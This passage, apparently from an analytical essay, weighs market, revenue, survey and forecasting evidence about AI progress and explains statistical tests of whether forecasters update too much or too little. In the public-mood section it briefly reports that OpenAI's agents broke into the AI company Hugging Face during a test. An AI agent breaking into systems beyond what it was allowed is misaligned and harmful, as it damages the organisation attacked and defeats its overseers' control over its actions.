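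Some of the industry's revenue also comes from its own investments. Nvidia has put $30 billion into OpenAI, which fills its data centres with Nvidia's chips. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends $8 billion of it on the maker's chips, the maker reports $8 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid anything. Chip sales are therefore good evidence of how much computing power developers will have, but weaker evidence that banks, hospitals or shops want what that computing power produces.

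The figures from these months differ a great deal in how much they reveal about AI itself:

| Observation | What it measures | Bearing on what AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2's record on the ECI | Capability | Direct, within the limits of the index |
| Anthropic's 13-fold revenue growth | Use | Moderate, since customers rarely keep paying for tools that don't work |
| OpenAI's reported shortfall | Use of one company's products | Weak, since customers may have gone to a rival |
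| Nvidia's sales | Spending on computing power | Indirect, through the models that developers can train later |
| Possible limits on data centres | Future computing power | Indirect, through slower progress later |
| Fund managers' survey | Expected returns | Very little |
| Huang's resignation, the late filing, bond yields | Returns and financing | Almost none |

### Railways and optical fibre

Railways and fibre-optic cable both became essential, but both ruined many of their early investors. Britain's railway mania collapsed in 1847 and wiped out thousands of investors. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies spent roughly $500 billion on networks. By 2001 only a few percent of the fibre in America was in use, and by 2002 the Nasdaq had lost almost 80% of its value. The fibre now carries today's internet traffic, but WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies collapsed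 before it filled up, as The Business Times recounts.

Suppose a cable costs $100 million to build and its owner borrows most of the money. Traffic takes years to arrive, the owner can't pay the interest, and a buyer takes the cable out of bankruptcy for $20 million. The cable works as well as it did before the sale, but if it later earns $5 million a year, the buyer makes 25% a year on the purchase price, while the builder would have made 5% on the construction cost.

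The fibre boom also relied on an outdated growth figure. Companies and officials repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found in 1998 that it had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996 but had since gone back to doubling roughly once a year. Over two years, traffic grows about 160-fold if it doubles every 100 days, but only fourfold if it doubles every year. A company that had built for the faster rate could go bankrupt even though traffic was still growing very quickly.

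AI investors may do worse than the earlier investors in fibre, because chips don't last for decades as fibre does. But a fall in spending wouldn't prove that the technology had disappointed. Martin (2026) quotes Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, who is optimistic about AI's economic returns but expects investment to stop growing once companies have built the equipment they need.

### How often steep rises end in a crash

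The economist Eugene Fama has long doubted that anyone can reliably identify a bubble before it bursts. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They searched American industry returns from 1926 to 2014 for cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. Of the 40 cases they found, 21 ended in a crash, which they defined as a fall in prices of 40% or more within the next two years.

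Fama was right about average returns, which were not unusually low after these steep rises. If half of such industries fall 40% and the other half gain 60%, an investor who buys them all still makes 10%. But the risk of a crash grew with the size of the rise, from about 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150. Some features of a boom, such as volatile prices and many new share issues, also helped predict a crash. The record listings of SpaceX and Anthropic in 2026 are therefore a reason for investors to be careful.

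These rates are hard to turn into a probability for AI. AI isn't a single industry in the data, so the answer depends on whether one counts chip makers, cloud companies or software firms, and from what date. Several of the 40 cases also come from the same few booms, so there are fewer than 40 independent cases.

A crash doesn't always end a boom either. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies points out in NDTV Profit's *Jefferies Calls Year-End Stock Rally After AI Chip Rout* that the chip index fell 55% and then reached a new high in January 1999. Wood takes this as evidence that the AI boom is only pausing, but it is only one precedent, and chip shares crashed again after 2000. The 27% fall in chip shares between early October and mid-November 2026 wouldn't count as a crash by the study's definition. The study also measured only prices, so even a reliable forecast of a crash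 would not show whether AI models will keep improving.

### What the market may know

Prices can still contain information that the public lacks, because traders who learn something early can profit from it. When the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, shares of Morton Thiokol, one of four main contractors, fell about 12% that day, while those of the other three fell about 3%. Months later, the official inquiry traced the disaster to a seal in Thiokol's rocket booster. In a 2003 study, Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin found no sign that insiders had sold, so it is still unclear how traders identified Thiokol.

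That case was unusually easy to interpret because there was one sudden event and four companies to compare. AI shares also react to elections, interest rates and scandals, but comparing companies still helps. If investors came to believe that models had stopped improving, shares in AI developers and chip makers should fall together, while shares in firms that AI threatens, such as call-centre operators, should rise. If all shares fall at once, the cause is more likely to be interest rates or the economy.

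Some investors know more than the public. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its listing. Several of them supply the company and can see what it orders. But suppliers also gain by keeping a large customer in business, so their purchase is weaker evidence than the same purchase by an equally well-informed investor that doesn't supply Anthropic.

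Interest rates may also reflect expectations about AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people who expected AI to make them much richer soon would save less, which would push rates up. On that view, faith in AI could lower some share prices by raising rates. But higher oil prices and strong manufacturing data were a simpler explanation for rising yields in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nasdaq-100 futures fall as Nvidia, Marvell and Intel shares slide*.

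Falling share prices can also slow the technology, because developers who can't raise enough money train fewer or smaller models. The pessimists would then be right partly because investors had listened to them. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) notes that the Australian data-centre company Firmus had already pulled back from a planned listing in October.

So far, the evidence that money has moved within AI is at least as clear as the evidence that it has left. The investment firm Altimeter reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure but asked for $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic raised over $107 billion during the retreat. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, and $203 billion of that falls due in the financial year that ends in January 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8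 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). These are promises to buy parts, and Nvidia's customers could still order fewer chips. Because data centres take a long time to build, a cut in orders for them in 2027 might not affect new models until 2028. An announcement of such a cut would be much better evidence of a coming slowdown in new models than another week of falls in Nvidia's share price.

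## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

Forecasters have expected too much of AI on some questions and too little on others. Every predicted date for human-level AI that has passed was too early, unless today's models already qualify. But forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, and in 2025 they badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. A commentator can therefore cite real examples to argue either that experts always promise too much or that they never see progress coming.

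### Dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of predicted dates for AI. Its database contains 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. This is suspicious, because people who said "in twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000 can't all have been right. One explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will hold the researcher to it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They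 rejected it because only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

Their most quoted finding was that experts' dates looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, and not whether the person was an expert. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had ended up in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the data:

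| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The cluster remains among AGI researchers and futurists, is weaker among other AI researchers and disappears among everyone else, although the numbers are small. Neither the 2012 study nor its corrected version measured accuracy, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. Yet years after the correction, Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* cited the 2012 study as showing that experts had been no more accurate than the public.

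Armstrong and Sotala's database also consists mostly of predictions that people chose to publish, and someone who expects no human-level AI for a century has little reason to write an article saying so. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, several times as many as had published predictions by then. Most of those surveyed thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The database counts the whole survey as one prediction.

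Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical reasons for distrusting dates have held up better than the comparison. People become good at judgements that they make repeatedly and get quick feedback on, and nobody has ever received feedback on a date for AGI. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which takes a fairly predictable amount of work, from "insight", which doesn't. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann Hypothesis, and mathematicians had sensibly declined to predict when it would be solved. Trends can help to date AGI if it needs only more computing power and engineering, but they help much less if it needs a new idea.

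### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach people who would never publish a date. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors of papers at leading AI conferences and journals four times, starting with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The main question is when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which the group defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the latest results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026:

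| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions barely changed between rounds, so new wording can't explain the large shift in forecasts from 2022 to 2023. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. But some of the change may come from asking different people, since AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023.

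The newest figures are also older than they look, because researchers answered in December 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 or any of the coding agents that impressed programmers a year later. Only 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

The last two columns of the table should nearly match, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The deployment lag that Sarma and colleagues mention shouldn't matter here, since respondents estimated when automation would become feasible, not when employers would adopt it. The 56-year difference in the latest round therefore seems to come mainly from the wording. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of what computers already do, while "every occupation" makes them think of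 surgeons and plumbers. AI Impacts says the reason is unclear.

Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance of an event reaches 50%, and asks others how likely the event is by a given year. The second question produces later dates. For example, the same person might answer 2045 to the first question but, when asked the second, give the event only a 35% chance by 2045.

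Wording also caused trouble in a newer project, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on an effective altruism forum, at first gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. After a reader objected, the institute corrected the wording to match its question, which was what share of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. The average answer was 23%. A panellist could give that answer from either of two very different beliefs about AI, that opinion will certainly split 23 to 77 or that there is a 23% chance everybody will agree progress was rapid.

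Nobody can yet check the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, and respondents expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years. Some of their forecasts were much too late or much too early. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best student scored 90, though the model used far more computing power than an ordinary user would pay for. Respondents also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots were still far from able to do so.

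Changes in expert opinion can also mislead. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed researchers in 2019, including some who had answered an earlier survey in 2016, and found that this group's 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and the next three AI Impacts surveys all produced earlier dates. The group was very small, with only 22 people answering one version of the question, so its shift says little about the whole field. Still, anyone who took the later date as a sign of slower progress would have been badly surprised.

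### Benchmark scores

A benchmark forecast has an answer within a year or two. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest with cash prizes in which forecasters predicted the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
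| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something (actions in short videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH forecast was much too low. The best score at the start was 6.9%, and forecasters didn't expect about 50% until 2025, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. The forecasters slightly overestimated progress on altered images, so they didn't underestimate progress in general. The error on MATH was also partly bad luck, because Google published Minerva in the last days of June, and a short delay would probably have made the forecast look much better.

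The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the second half of 2022, compared two kinds of forecaster. Some were specialists in AI and other fields, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Three years later the institute looked up how likely each group had thought what actually happened:

| Outcome by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
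|---|---|---|
| MATH score at least as high as the real one | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score at least as high | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) score at least as high | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, giving the real outcomes between two and four times as much probability. The four outcomes weren't independent, because they all depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so multiplying these ratios to get odds of more than 60 to 1 in the experts' favour would overstate the evidence. On the tournament's questions as a whole, which covered many subjects besides AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both also overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so a general habit of expecting too little from technology doesn't explain their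 errors on AI.

The pattern seems to be continuing. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress. That panel had given AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these problems, and if the proof reported in November 2026 holds up, it came 14 years before that deadline. A success that early would be some evidence that the forecast was too low, though one case can't refute a 60% forecast.

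People have recorded far fewer forecasts about work that has no answer key. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is an exception. Before the experiments, twelve of its co-authors estimated the chance that an agent, given a research question, would write a paper good enough for the researchers who had originally worked on that question. Seven said 30% or less, four said 40% to 60%, and one said 95%. Seven of the twelve also expected creativity and judgement to be the most likely cause of failure. The original researchers then rejected both of the agents' papers.

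Two results can rule out very little. If the two attempts were independent, someone who gave each a 10% chance of success would expect both to fail 81% of the time, and someone who gave each a 30% chance would expect this 49% of the time, a likelihood ratio of less than 2. But someone who gave each a 95% chance would expect two failures only one time in 400.

### Forecasts for 2025

The broadest test of short-range forecasts so far is a survey that AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Respondents predicted that year's AI results in programming, mathematics, cybersecurity and computer use, as well as AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI and AI Digest scored the answers a year later. The capability forecasts were roughly right on average, but the forecast for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was too low, at about $16 billion compared with an actual figure of about $30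 billion.

An average can hide large errors, because a forecast that is ten points too high on one benchmark cancels out one that is ten points too low on another. Even so, this result was much better than what Steinhardt's forecasters managed in 2022. One year of success doesn't show that forecasters have learned to predict AI, since trends may simply have held in 2025.

The revenue error is more interesting because actual revenue was nearly double the forecast, which conflicts with a popular account of that year. Wiblin quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thought models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists predicted but useful only as fast as pessimists predicted. If he was right, revenue should have fallen short of forecasts by people who were right about capabilities. Patel could fairly reply that revenue reflects what customers hope to gain from AI, not what they have gained,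 and that much of it came from programmers. But a writer who cites slow adoption in 2025 as a fact still has to explain the $30 billion in revenue.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions from *AI 2027*. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but that progress in 2025 had averaged about 65% of the scenario's pace on the quantitative ones. For example, the scenario had agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score that August was about 75%. The many faulty tests that OpenAI later found in the benchmark may explain some of that shortfall.

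At 65% of the pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take 37 months, which moves it from April 2027 to May 2028. That calculation assumes a constant pace, but *AI 2027* is mainly a claim about what happens once AI speeds up AI research, and nearly all of that comes after 2025. The mediocre grade for the first nine months is therefore only weak evidence against the rest of the scenario, just as a good grade would have been only weak support. The group also chose its own grading methods, though it deserves credit for publishing an unfavorable result. The title of a November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), suggests that the group has since become more confident again: "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

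### Public mood and measured progress

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz paid people to judge whether passages about AI in New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 were optimistic or pessimistic. Coverage of AI shrank after the boom of the 1980s and grew sharply from 2009. Optimistic passages outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout, although worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI became more common toward the end.

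The amount of coverage followed the field's fortunes fairly well, but its tone did not. A reader who judged progress by how hopeful the coverage was would have missed the AI winter that began around 1987. The study covers one newspaper and ends long before ChatGPT's release.

For later years, the most useful series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited:

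| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

The jump in Pew's poll came between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT became famous and OpenAI released GPT-4, so the public had good reason to notice AI. But the poll results didn't change after April 2024, when the ECI record began rising about twice as fast as before, or during the excitement over o3. Pew ran the 2025 survey in June, two months before GPT-5 came out, so it can't show how the public reacted to that model.

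Pew's question is an imperfect test of whether people believe AI is improving quickly, because it measures concern. Someone may become more worried because models have improved, or because their boss overestimates them. People can also hold views that seem contradictory. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

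Events may have shifted the public mood again in 2026. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article suggested in September that fear of catastrophe had entered public consciousness within two months. Its reasons were mostly about safety: OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning. The break-in is some evidence of what agents can do, and the resignation is much less. Without a repeated poll, it is hard to tell how far opinion outside the news business has shifted.

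### Who gets asked

Samples explain some of the largest disagreements between surveys. A survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 had a median date of 2040 for human-level AI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that the largest group of respondents, 72 people, had been attending a conference on AGI. People who think AGI is centuries away rarely go to one. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni instead polled Fellows of the main American AI society, 92.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. (Superintelligence is a higher standard than human-level AI, so the contrast is not as stark as it looks.)

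The gap persists with current models. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the study, whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Of the adults, 39% said yes, compared with 91% of the staff. The staff have seen models that the public hasn't. They also chose to work at an AI company, spend their days with people who made the same choice, and stand to gain if they are right.

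A small sample and a loose definition can produce an even more striking figure. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22% said AGI already existed, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a far easier standard to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply. Most of the difference between this poll and AI Impacts' estimate of 2042 could come from asking different people a different question, rather than from researchers becoming much more optimistic in two years.

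### Which forecasts get a score

A forecast can be graded only once its outcome is known, and that can make good forecasters look biased. Suppose a panel gives each of ten milestones a median date of 2030 and is exactly right, with five arriving before then and five after. If two have arrived by 2026, anyone grading the panel that year has only those two results, and the panel's date was at least three years too late for both. The Mathematical Olympiad question has this problem. The median superforecaster expected an AI gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, and their errors became visible only because the medal came early.

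Armstrong and Sotala's 15 failed predictions have the opposite bias. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was bound to be too early. Questions with a fixed deadline, such as the best MATH score on 30 June 2022, avoid both problems because they have an answer whatever happens.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. It had settled five of them by September. The one that came true was that AI would reach the gold standard at the Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is good evidence against trusting highly publicized short-range predictions. It can't show that AI forecasts in general are too optimistic, because cautious forecasts seldom become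 famous, and a prediction that AI will never do something can't be proved right by any date.

### From benchmarks to AGI

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts with known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of such forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Waiting won't fully solve the problem, because each definition of AGI will have only one arrival date.

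Skill at predicting benchmarks is weak evidence of skill at predicting AGI, because the date of AGI also depends on what the benchmarks leave out. Three forecasters could all correctly predict that METR's time horizon will double every four months from 16 hours, and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. The first might expect it when models can do a month of human work, or about 167 hours, which is just over a year away. The second might expect it at ten working years, or 20,000 hours, which is about three and a half years away. The third might think that no horizon on clean, checkable tasks is enough, because AGI also needs to learn on the job. Their perfect records on METR's measure would give no reason to prefer one of these views over another.

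The 2022 tournament provides a little evidence that this happens in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. Participants who predicted the next three years equally well still disagreed widely about that chance.

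## Testing whether forecasts move too much or too little

Nobody can yet check a date for AGI against the outcome, but how a forecast changes can reveal mistakes sooner. The checks start from the rule that a rational forecaster expects no change in her probability on average. Suppose she gives a 60% probability to a model passing a certain test this year, and expects to say 70% after next week's product launch. If she has good reason to expect 70%, she should say 70% today. She can still expect the launch to change her mind, but the possible rises and falls, each weighted by its probability, must cancel out.

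A run of moves in one direction doesn't necessarily break the rule. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he has a 50% chance of a gaffe in each of the last three weeks, his chance of winning starts at 12.5%. Every week without a gaffe doubles it, to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. Each week the probability was just as likely to drop to zero, so the run of rises doesn't show that the forecaster was slow to catch up, though it might look that way to someone who saw only the rises.

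### Movement and uncertainty

The two economists turned this rule into a test, which appeared in its final form in the journal version of their paper (2021). For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, it uses two quantities:

> movement = the sum of the squared changes in *p*
>
> uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability changes from *p* to *q*, then:

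> (*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, the forecaster already knows 2*p* − 1, and *p* − *q* averages zero because the next change is unpredictable, so their product averages zero too.

The chance that two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

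Now take a reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030. An impressive model raises this to 50%, a disappointing one lowers it to 25%, a third raises it to 45%, and a bad month brings it back to 30%:

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 0.0400 | −0.0400 |
| 50% to 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 25% to 45% | 0.0400 | −0.0600 |
| 45% to 30% | 0.0225 | 0.0375 |
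| Total | 0.1650 | 0 |

A rational forecaster who starts at 30% should expect a total movement of 0.21 by the time the answer is known. This reader has already moved 0.165 but is no closer to an answer, so they should expect another 0.21 of movement.

A single path like this proves nothing, though it looks bad. A rational forecaster at 30% has at most a 60% chance of ever reaching 50%, because a higher chance would put the average future probability above 30%. From 50%, the chance of later falling to 25% is at most two-thirds. Multiplying the limits for all four moves gives up to a 17% chance of swings at least this large, so the reader may have received mixed news and judged it correctly.

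A single series of forecasts can show that a forecaster is updating irrationally only if it is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% would show movement above about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and their calculations suggest that the true threshold is nearer 1.3. Even reaching 1.3 would take six jumps between 25% and 75%. Too little movement is even harder to detect, because a rational forecaster's probability can reach certainty in tiny steps, for example as a politician goes many weeks without a gaffe.

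The practical solution is to average over many paths. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when total movement in the data is at least 3. Reaching 3 would take 19 paths like the reader's, on questions that don't all depend on the same news.

### What excess movement looks like

Excess movement, meaning more movement than the reduction in uncertainty can justify, usually comes from overreacting to new evidence or forgetting old evidence. For example, a commentator might judge whether AI is on course for some milestone only by the latest monthly release. If each release points the right way 75% of the time, the commentator says 75% after a good one and 25% after a bad one. Every reversal adds 0.25 to the movement, which is as much as a forecaster starting at 50% should expect over the life of the question. The commentator would reverse about four times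 in a year.

This commentator is also perfectly calibrated. Calibration doesn't measure how successive forecasts relate to each other, so good calibration doesn't show that someone weighs new evidence against old.

Milder forgetting also shows up in the test. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters who gave their earlier opinion 95% of its proper weight moved 14% too much, and those who gave it 75% moved almost two and a half times as much as they should have. A stubborn forecaster, who reacts too weakly to every piece of news, moves too little for the amount of uncertainty resolved.

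Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much, and 64% of the volunteers showed some excess movement. Random reporting errors probably don't explain this, because they would have had to be implausibly large, typically about 13 percentage points for someone at 50%. The tendency was also fairly stable among people who forecast more often than average, with a correlation of 0.71 between their excess movement in the first and second halves of the year.

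Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came much closer to the rule. During nearly 300,000 sports events, they moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% once the researchers removed very small trades. This may mean that a market cancels out its members' overreactions, but the difference could also arise because the bettors were watching sport and had money at stake, while the volunteers were forecasting politics and earned nothing extra for accuracy. The test doesn't always find too much movement, as a baseball website's automatic predictions moved 7% too little.

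A forecaster can also make both mistakes. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If the same is true of forecasts about AI, a reader might treat a routine product launch with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as if the ratio were 1.5, and a major scientific result with a ratio of 10 as if it were 4. The reader would change their mind too much in most months and too little in the few with strong evidence. Over a year, the two errors could partly cancel, and total movement might look about right.

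### Why dates need care

The test needs the probability of a yes-or-no event, but most people quote AI timelines as dates, which can move predictably even if the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose that, from 2025 onward, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already. At the start of 2025 the median date is 2031, because the chance of arrival within seven years is 52%. If 2025 passes without AGI, the same calculation starts a year later and gives 2032. The median slips by a year every year until AGI arrives, which could look like endless postponement even though the forecaster still gives AGI the same 10% chance each year.

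The average date does obey the rule. In this example, it is 2034 at the start of 2025. There is a 90% chance that it will slip by one year and a 10% chance that AGI will arrive in 2025, nine years earlier than the average, so the expected change is zero. But people who look at the record before AGI arrives see only the slips.

A probability for a fixed deadline is easier to test. The forecaster gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2034. That chance rises to 100% if AGI arrives in 2025 and falls to 61% if it doesn't. Each year without AGI is slight evidence against an early arrival, and a forecaster who has published such probabilities can show how much of a change in the forecast came from the passage of time alone.

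Average dates are also hard to test on their own. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of average forecasts could come from a rational person if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. A jump from 2035 to 2045 would be astonishing from somebody who had been sure that AGI would arrive in the 2030s, but much less surprising from somebody who had thought it might take until 2200. The test therefore also requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was, because a rational forecaster's expected squared movement in the average equals the expected fall in the variance of the forecast. Headlines that report only "2031" or "2033" omit that uncertainty.

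### Whether revisions go far enough

For a quantity that people forecast repeatedly, such as inflation or a benchmark score, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, offer another test. It asks whether a forecast's latest revision predicts its error:

> outcome − forecast = *a* + *b* × (forecast − previous forecast) + noise

If *b* is zero, revisions don't predict the errors that follow. If *b* is positive, forecasters underreact, so forecasts that have just risen tend to still be too low, and those that have just fallen tend to still be too high. If *b* is negative, forecasters overreact, so revisions in either direction tend to go too far.

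A positive *b* for an average forecast needn't mean that anyone is reasoning badly. Suppose 90 people expect the best score on a benchmark to be 60% next year. New results justify a forecast of 75%, but 30 of the 90 haven't seen them. The average rises only to 70%. If 75% turns out to be right, the average has moved 10 points and is still 5 too low, which gives a *b* of 0.5. In general, if a share λ of forecasters hasn't updated, then:

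> *b* = λ / (1 − λ)

In the 2010 working-paper version, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a positive *b* for American professionals' inflation forecasts since 1969. If the cause was infrequent updating, the forecasters updated only every six to seven months on average. The result could also arise if they all updated constantly but cautiously because their information was noisy.

Big events reduced the delay. The average forecast became more responsive a few quarters into recessions, and professional forecasts reacted with little delay to the attacks of 11 September 2001. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that people underreact to strong evidence, because the two studies measure different things. People can notice a dramatic event immediately and still underestimate what it means. For example, forecasters could hardly have missed ChatGPT's release, but they may have misjudged what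 it implied about later models.

### Individual overreaction and slow averages

In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues ran the same regression on individual forecasters as well as on averages. They used 22 series of American forecasts of variables such as economic growth, housing and interest rates. For the average forecast, *b* was positive in 17 of the 22 series, which suggests underreaction, but for individual forecasters it was negative in 14, which suggests overreaction.

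These results are compatible because each forecaster reacts to different information. Suppose everyone expects a benchmark score of 50%, and then each runs a private trial. Past experience shows that a forecast should move only halfway toward a trial's result. A forecaster whose trial suggests 90% should therefore forecast 70%, but one who overreacts moves three-quarters of the way and forecasts 80%, which is 10 points too high on average.

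If the score is really going to be 70%, the trial results will vary but average 70%. Everyone's forecasts, including the exaggerated ones, will then average 65%. That is 5 points too low, because each person has overreacted to their own trial but hasn't reacted to anyone else's.

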